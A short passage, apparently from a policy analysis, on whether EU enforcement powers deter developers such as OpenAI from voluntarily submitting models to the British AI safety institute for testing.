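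There is little direct evidence of how developers would react if institutes' findings were used for enforcement. OpenAI gave the British institute its Astra model in September 2026, a month after the AI Office's powers took effect, so those powers alone did not end voluntary testing. But the institute had no known arrangement to send its results to Brussels. The cases that the Commission may soon open against OpenAI and Anthropic also stem from real-world incidents rather than an institute's test, so developers have not yet seen a voluntary test lead to a fine.
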